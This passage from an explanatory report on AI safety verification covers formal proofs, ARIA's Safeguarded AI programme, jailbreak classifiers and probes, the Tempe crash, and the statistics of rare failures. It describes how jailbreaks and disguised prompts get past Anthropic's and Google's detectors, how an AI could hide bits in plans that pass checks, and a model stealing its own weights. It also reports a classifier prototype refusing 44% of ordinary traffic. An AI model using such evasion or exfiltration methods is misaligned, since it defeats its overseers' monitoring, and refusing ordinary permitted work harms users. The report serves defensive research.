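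One proposal is to approve a system for a limited period and shut it down, or move it to a safe mode, if nobody can verify it again in time. Short periods make each proof easier but don't by themselves make the system safer. If each hour's proof guarantees a 96.5% probability of safety, the 24 guarantees still multiply to 42% for the day. Renewal helps if engineers use the latest observations to correct the model and so reduce ε.

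They also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with sensor readings, and a trustworthy backup that takes over when the two diverge. The monitor would detect that a cart's brakes had weakened, provided the cart braked gently enough beforehand for the change to show in time. It can't detect a change in something it doesn't measure. The reply gives the example of a table-tennis robot trained in simulation, whose designers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, although nobody has proved how far the approximation can differ from real rubber. A monitor could notice a deviation and switch controllers, but a late switch on a road could kill someone rather than just lose a point.

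Some critics also worry that a very intelligent AI could hide dangerous information in solutions that pass every check. If 1,024 plans meet the specification equally well, the AI can convey 10 bits to an accomplice by choosing one of them. The reply suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline. Where that is too strict, the verifier could limit the number of acceptable solutions. Unlike the proposals for biology, this defence needs no model of the accomplice.

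### What became of ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this line of work since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a gatekeeper, a verified component that checks what the AI proposes.

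The programme changed course in late 2025. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA had been about to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway and thought ARIA would probably select no applicant. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, now directs the programme. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this machine-learning work into tools for formal modelling and proof. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

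Progress in AI has answered the objection that proofs would take too much expert labour. A comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cited experts' forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The forecasts held up well. Claude has proved security properties of 123 software libraries, and Anthropic says this kind of work used to take experts years. But Dickson had already expected AI to help with proofs, and argued that the harder problems come earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann now also sees the difficulty concentrated there. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit.

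The shift to cybersecurity mostly avoids the objections about biology, harm and starting states, because software has exact rules of behaviour and a program can read its own data directly, without a camera. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet, which power grids and air traffic control increasingly use. He chose this area because results come faster there and because AI is giving more people the means to launch sophisticated attacks, so his choice is only weak evidence that modelling the physical world has failed. The programme still funds theory for systems that combine software, physics and chance, with applications such as balancing an energy grid, but it is due to end in 2027.

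*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project from ARIA's cybersecurity call whose collaborators include Imperial College London and EPFL. Keystone aims to prove that the software that runs language models for users is correct. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a model's weights and the preceding text exactly determine how it calculates the next token (a word or part of one). A proof would show that the server performs this calculation correctly, but the server would still give dangerous advice if the correct calculation produced it.

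Other useful properties concern the data that leaves a building. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes verified networks that cannot send out more than a set amount of data. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. Stealing all the weights over the network would take at least 200 days, whether the thief is an employee, a hacker or the model itself. The proof needs no definition of theft. The limit wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the building also needs guards.

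A single grid operator can do this kind of hardening without an international agreement. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* adds that superhuman AI could justify levels of protection that would otherwise be too expensive, because a well-defended grid would make it harder for an escaped model to take over the world. Hardening the grid is a much more modest aim than proving the model itself safe.

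### Two impossibility results

The objections so far concern how well a proof matches the world. Two papers from 2026 argue that verification has limits even when the rules are exact.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers records of what an AI system received, what it did and which policy applied. K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a record x, the shortest-program length that Floridi used to measure scope. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system there is a threshold beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

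x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n.

The proof is by contradiction. If the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search its proofs for the first such statement and print the x in it. Suppose the search program takes 10,000 bits. Adding the number n = 1,000,000 takes only a few dozen more, so x has a description of little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the system's proof that the shortest description of x is longer than a million bits.

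For some policies, a fixed verifier can certify every compliant record, however complex the records are. For example, a policy might limit an arm's speed to 1 m/s, with each record containing the speed followed by a camera image. The image can be arbitrarily complex, but the verifier needs to read only the speed. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because Gregory Chaitin's 1974 result limits what a formal system can prove about a record's complexity, not about its compliance. Hasan's recommendation to attach a separate proof to each output is good engineering, but if his conclusion were true, some compliant outputs would have no proof to attach.

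Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a sounder result in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. In the paper's setup, an AI writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether to run it. A program must never perform a certain operation, such as opening a safe. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook, and every approval must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The result is that no such rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

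One way to see this is to write a program that searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook approved the program, the program would find the approval and open the safe, so the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore never approves it, and the program searches forever without opening the safe, which makes it safe but unapproved. The program needs to contain little more than a copy of the rulebook, so a sound rulebook of n bits always fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. Adding that program to the rulebook makes a longer rulebook, which fails to approve another safe program.

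Under some rules, unsafe programs are easier to identify, since running one long enough will reveal the violation. Running a program may not reveal a violation of other rules, such as one requiring it to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. If the report stops after page three with one secret but continues with the other, the program may be leaking the secret or may just be slower in the first case, and waiting longer won't show which. A time limit makes every rule decidable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right takes nearly as long as running the program to the limit.

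Useful verifiers are still possible despite this result. A gatekeeper can refuse the self-searching program without losing anything that anyone wanted. Compilers already reject some correct programs because they can't establish that the programs are correct, and programmers rewrite them. An AI can do the same, and a developer needs only one design that does the job and has a proof. The proof for the braking cart takes a few lines and covers an unlimited run. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle is not typical and comes from programs built to cause it. He also shows that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, with some freedom over whether to include the rest.

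A sound verifier's usefulness in practice depends on how many useful actions it refuses. The theorem doesn't give that number, so engineers have to measure it, as Debenedetti and colleagues did for CaMeL. Refusal must also be safe, which is easy for a gatekeeper that can simply not run a program but much harder for a car in motorway traffic.

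## Building a concept detector and measuring its errors

A learned detector can recognise concepts that nobody has defined exactly. People can label a photograph "person" or a message "threat" without being able to state the rule they follow. A training algorithm uses thousands of these labelled examples to produce a program that labels new cases.

Detectors are also easy to revise. Anthropic built one set of classifiers to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then changed the written rules and retrained to get a set for chemical weapons alone. Anthropic already relies on classifiers to screen conversations with Claude, and Google runs detectors on its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

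### Kinds of detector

A perception network turns sensor data into labelled objects, usually with a position and a score for each. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares these scores with people's labels and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the difference.

Text classifiers learn in the same way, but real examples of the most dangerous messages are scarce, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated examples. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers of each kind. The researchers had these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.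 They trained one classifier to check the user's request and another to score the answer after every token, so the system can stop an answer midway. Including ordinary harmless queries in the training data helped limit false alarms.

A probe is a much smaller detector that uses a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

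s = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns s into a score between 0 and 1. The model has to compute x anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

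*Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live traffic, points out that a probe can raise a flag before the model writes anything harmful, because activations exist while the model is still processing the prompt. The engineer also has to choose whether the system lets the answer through or blocks it if the probe itself fails.

Scoring every token complicates training, because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens the probe scores highest, so a low score early in a dangerous conversation is barely penalised. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so a single odd word doesn't trigger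 the detector. Their probe missed fewer attacks with both changes than with either alone.

None of these detectors shows why it produced a particular output. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) introduced a model in which one network scores a list of named concepts and a second computes the decision from those scores alone. In one experiment, the concepts were features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the decision was a grade for the severity of arthritis. Training needs labels for every concept, which takes a lot of expert time, but a doctor can then correct a wrong concept score and see how the grade changes.

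Engineers can also add concept detectors to a trained network. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe (2022) attaches small linear models to a layer of a vision network and trains each on a few labelled images to locate one concept, such as an eye. These models supply predicates for rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If a concept model detects an eye where the network detects no obstacle, one of them is probably wrong. Schwalbe found that such checks could uncover a substantial number of errors while a network was running.

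### Thresholds and rare dangers

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Suppose also that the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and the scores of dangerous requests follow a curve of the same width centred 5.4 standard deviations higher. The table shows the effect of four thresholds, measured in standard deviations above the average harmless score.

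| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Dangerous requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 0.1% | 1% | about 100 | 100,000 |
| 3.09 | 1% | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 |
| 3.72 | 4.5% | 0.01% | about 96 | 1,000 |
| 4.26 | 12.5% | 0.001% | about 88 | 100 |

Suppose a detector screens 10 million harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones. If it catches 99% of the dangerous requests and has a 0.1% false alarm rate, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and 99 true ones. Only about 1 flag in 100 is right, because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to 1. Raising the threshold to 4.26 cuts the false alarms to 100, but the detector then misses 12 or 13 dangerous requests instead of one. These figures assume that scores follow neat curves, which real scores rarely do, so engineers have to measure this trade-off on data.

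A second detector that checks only the flagged requests would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it flags 95% of the dangerous requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 10,099 requests flagged at the 3.09 threshold, it would flag 94 dangerous and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the final flags would be right. It can be slow and use a lot of compute because it runs on only 0.1% of the traffic. However, the pair misses six dangerous requests, five more than the first detector alone. Lowering the first threshold would recover at most one of them, because the second detector misses the other five.

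The assumed 1% may also be too low, since the second detector receives the harmless requests that the first rated most dangerous. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them, 2,000 false alarms would remain. A second detector therefore helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first.

Long conversations also make false alarms more likely because a detector scores them many times. If each of 100 independent checks had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 9.5% of harmless sessions would contain at least one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calibrates thresholds on whole sessions because a single false alarm can interrupt harmless work.

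The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues at Google chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts so heavily because attacks are very rare.

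### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's first prototype resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the new version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that was not statistically significant.

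Human attackers can adapt in ways that a fixed set of prompts can't. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. An automatic grader showed participants when an answer was detailed enough, which is help that a real attacker would lack.

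The first system judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could disguise each to look harmless by itself. In its successor, a probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier that sees both sides of the conversation. For escalated exchanges, the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. When they ran the system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

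The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of the target questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
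| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly saves a lot of compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The 87% drop in refusal rate that Anthropic describes is from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the older design.

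No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort. The disguises used to get past classifiers can also make a model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, one kind of disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. None of these figures gives the miss rate in real use, because nobody knows how many dangerous requests went unnoticed.

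*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a further layer, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This comparison doesn't count misuse that both overlooked. A 1% rate would produce 100,000 false flags in 10 million harmless conversations, so the method is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to refusing requests.

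Faults elsewhere in a system can make a detector ineffective. During the prototype's trial, Sharma and colleagues found a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a larger gap, which lasted 11 months and left those conversations unprotected, however low the classifier's miss rate.

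### Google's probes for Gemini

Cyberattacks are an especially hard subject for a detector because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models instructed to classify the same prompts. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, designed one of the probes. The table gives some of the results.

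| Detector | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Misses, short attacks | Misses, attacks in very long prompts | Misses, disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% |
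| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The simple probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 50 belong to an attack and score +10 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the attack. But taking a maximum can cause more false alarms in long prompts, because every extra token is another chance for one. One variant flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

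The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining prompts to Gemini. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of the attacks that another language model had rewritten as natural-sounding stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their miss rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the subjects and attacks were different.

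### Detectors that track the wrong thing

A detector can score well in tests because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the concept in the data. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from hospitals outside the training data. The networks could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia cases than others, so the hospital was a useful clue. A detector meant to find people in a warehouse could similarly learn to detect orange vests. If everyone in the training and test images wears one, the measured miss rate could be 2% even if the detector misses most visitors without vests.

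A probe can respond to a prompt's topic instead of the user's intention. Google's selected probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, which suggests that it partly detects talk about security. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless science questions than their separate classifiers did. Such questions are a small part of all traffic, so an average error rate hides these mistakes. Engineers therefore need test cases in which the topic appears without the harmful intention, such as a request to explain a famous security breach, and should report the results for them separately.

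Concept bottleneck models should make such mistakes visible, but their concept scores can contain information beyond the named concept, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a model controls when the warehouse arm stops. Its only named concept is "person", but it is also trained to stop the arm for dogs. The first network might learn to output 0.03 for an empty room and 0.08 for a dog. Both scores mean "no person", yet the second network can learn to stop the arm at 0.08. An engineer inspecting the concept would not see that the decision depends on dogs. If the engineer changed the score from 0.08 to 0 to correct it, the arm would keep moving towards the dog.

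*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrated leakage with models that performed better than chance even when the named concepts should have been useless for the task. Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 removes most of the extra information the scores carry, but it often lowers accuracy because a short list of concepts rarely covers everything the decision needs. Schwalbe's linear concept models make it possible to check whether a network's internal representation of a concept stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a pedestrian's height.

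### Unstable labels in the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s). At the system's maximum braking of 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 29 metres to stop, plus the distance it travelled while the braking force built up. But the system kept changing its label for her, and the path it predicted for her changed with the label.

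| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
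| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the system did not use her earlier positions, so it never used the evidence that she was steadily crossing the road. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that objects labelled "other" would stay where they were. Even with the right label, the system might not have predicted at first that she would cross, because away from a crosswalk it could predict a crossing only from her movement, after tracking her continuously as a pedestrian.

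When the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Like a higher threshold, the delay reduced false alarms but made the system respond late to real dangers or miss them. Uber relied on the human operator to deal with those dangers, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving.

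The sensors tracked the woman until the crash, so a test that only checked whether they found an object would have counted this as a success. To find the fault, testers would have had to follow the labels over several seconds and check what the planner did with them. After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then replayed the sensor data through the revised software. Uber reported that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was a single replay of a crash the engineers already knew about. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms on the road, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

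## How much evidence a low failure rate needs

Uber's revised software passed its replay of the Tempe crash, but software that failed in 19 out of 20 such situations would still have a 1 in 20 chance of passing a single replay. Showing that failures are rare takes many trials, and the rarer they have to be, the more trials it takes.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector has a miss rate p, and testers try it on n independent cases that are typical of what it will meet in use. It gets through all of them without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so testers reject that value of p. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

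(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the warehouse camera misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, testers need to see 3,000 people approach without a miss. If the camera misses one of them, the testers need about 4,740 approaches with no further miss. (The earlier bound of 3.6% for Yang and Wang's 100 clean runs is higher than 3% because it is the top of a two-sided interval.)

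The trials have to be independent. A video of one worker walking up to the arm may contain 3,000 frames, but a camera that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next, so the video counts as little more than one trial.

The rule also works for failures per hour or per mile:

| Rate to be shown | Failure-free evidence needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missed person in 1,000 | 3,000 approaches | 30 days at 100 approaches a day |
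| 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 65 days for 100 cars |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for one system |

The two road rates are those of American drivers in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates the mileage for deaths, assuming that the cars drive day and night at an average of 25 mph. Driving the 275 million miles without a death would show only that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers. If their death rate were the same as human drivers', estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Commercial fleets are now larger and build up miles faster, but the required mileage grows as the cars become safer.

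### Rates that testing can't reach

Regulators most often quote a limit of one failure per billion hours for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this limit is not too strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

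Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find bugs doesn't help much. For one program Butler and Finelli analysed, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

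Testing is feasible for a system that makes few decisions, if engineers can test each one quickly. For a program that decides once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Engineers can also test a chat filter quickly, but someone has to establish the right answer for every case. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one person in a million requires 3 million labelled images of people. At five seconds an image, that is about two years of full-time work, and if the labellers get one image in 1,000 wrong, their mistakes will far outnumber the detector's.

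Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could make up the difference. They calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of a system, t₀ hours without failure give it a chance of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a million of lasting a billion. The developer's record adds less than one might hope. If a team's last ten projects all met their reliability target, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance. Combining the two kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, but nowhere near enough.

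A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can rule that out. Retraining a network may change every parameter, so the old test results carry over even less well than they do after a one-line code change.

### Why redundancy rarely multiplies

Engineers often try to reach low rates by adding a second detector. If two cameras each miss 1% of people and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000. In general, the probability that both miss is

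p₁·p₂ + c

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and c is the covariance of the errors. Independence makes c zero, but c is positive when the same cases are hard for both detectors.

Suppose one approach in ten happens in dim light. Each camera misses 9.1% of people in dim light and 0.1% in good light, so it misses 1% overall. Even if the cameras' errors are independent within each kind of light, both cameras miss about one person in 1,200, which is about eight times the one in 10,000 you get by multiplying 1% by 1%.

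In the 1980s, engineers relied on independence for software as well. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two separately written programs and compared their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

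The programs were good individually, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Several programmers had made the same subtle mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. These mistakes did not come from the specification.

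In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as the task required. This mistake appeared in all three languages.

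Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and any two good ones could outvote it. The gain would be smaller for a team that had already thrown out its worst program.

Neural networks share errors too. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines probes on different language models that judge whether claims are true. With one common type of probe, both probes in a pair were wrong on nearly 9% of claims, compared with about 4% if their errors were independent. That is a correlation of roughly 0.3. Pairing models from different families made no clear difference. A safety detector should make far fewer errors than these probes, but the same correlation increases joint errors by a larger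 factor when errors are rare. Two cameras with 1% miss rates and that correlation would both miss about 3 people in 1,000, thirty times as many as independent cameras would.

Using more accurate models may not make their errors overlap less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work in insurance, found in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) that errors overlap most when models share algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. Buying detectors from two different companies therefore gives little protection against shared errors if both companies trained on the same public dataset.

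The way a system combines its detectors also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A robot arm can instead stop when either detector reports a person, so that it fails only when both miss. This causes more unnecessary stops, since two detectors with independent 3% false alarm rates would together raise false alarms in 5.9% of harmless cases. Pairing a camera with a laser scanner should also lead to fewer shared misses than pairing two cameras, because dim light doesn't affect the scanner.

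Testers can't assume that a pair's errors are independent, so they have to measure how often both fail. Butler and Finelli show how a test that is too short can mislead. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers might then assume independence and calculate a joint rate of one failure in 10 billion hours, which is a thousand times too low.

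### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a detector's threshold so that its average miss rate stays below a chosen level. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer describe the method in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). It works for any detector because it uses only the order of the detector's scores.

Suppose the warehouse has 19 images of people that it didn't use for training. An engineer runs the detector on them and sets the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores. The detector then misses the next person only if that person's score is lower than all 19. If each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, this happens with probability 1/20, or 5%. More generally, with n images and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the chance of a miss is at most

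k/(n + 1).

With 999 images, an engineer could use the tenth-lowest score and guarantee a failure rate of at most 1%. The same argument gives error ranges for measurements. If a network's largest error on 19 known distances is 8 centimetres, the chance that its next error is larger is at most 5%.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. It fails if the 19 images were taken in summer and the next person arrives in a winter coat, or if an engineer picks the clearest images for calibration.

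The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 images that the engineer might have collected. An unlucky set gives too high a threshold, and in one set out of 20, the true miss rate exceeds 14.6%. This is also the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate after 19 trials without a miss. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the evidence that a low rate needs. A guarantee of one miss in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration images.

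The 5% is also an average over people. If 1 person in 16 is crouching, the detector could miss half of those who crouch and 2% of everyone else and still meet the guarantee. An engineer who suspects this can calibrate separately on images of crouching people, but can't do so for a group that nobody has thought of.

### When the inputs change

Every figure in this section depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make this explicit. They define a network's error rate as

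G = Σ O(x), summed over every input x that the network gets wrong,

where O(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. Engineers call O the operational profile. If O changes, so does G, even though the network is the same.

Suppose the warehouse camera misses 1% of people by day and 10% at dusk. If 5% of approaches happen at dusk, the overall miss rate is 1.45%. If a new evening shift raises that share to 40%, the miss rate rises to 4.6%. An engineer who has measured both conditions can calculate this in advance. But 1 approach in 1,000 next year might involve something new, such as a person on an electric scooter. The camera might miss all of these, which would add about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate. Even a billion trials without a miss last year would not rule that out, because none of them included the new case.

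Distribution shift undermines conformal guarantees in the same way, because the new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones. It can also make two detectors fail together when a scooter appears, if neither was trained on scooters. Littlewood and Strigini observed that nobody could predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between environments. Attackers are even harder to allow for, because they adapt to the detector.

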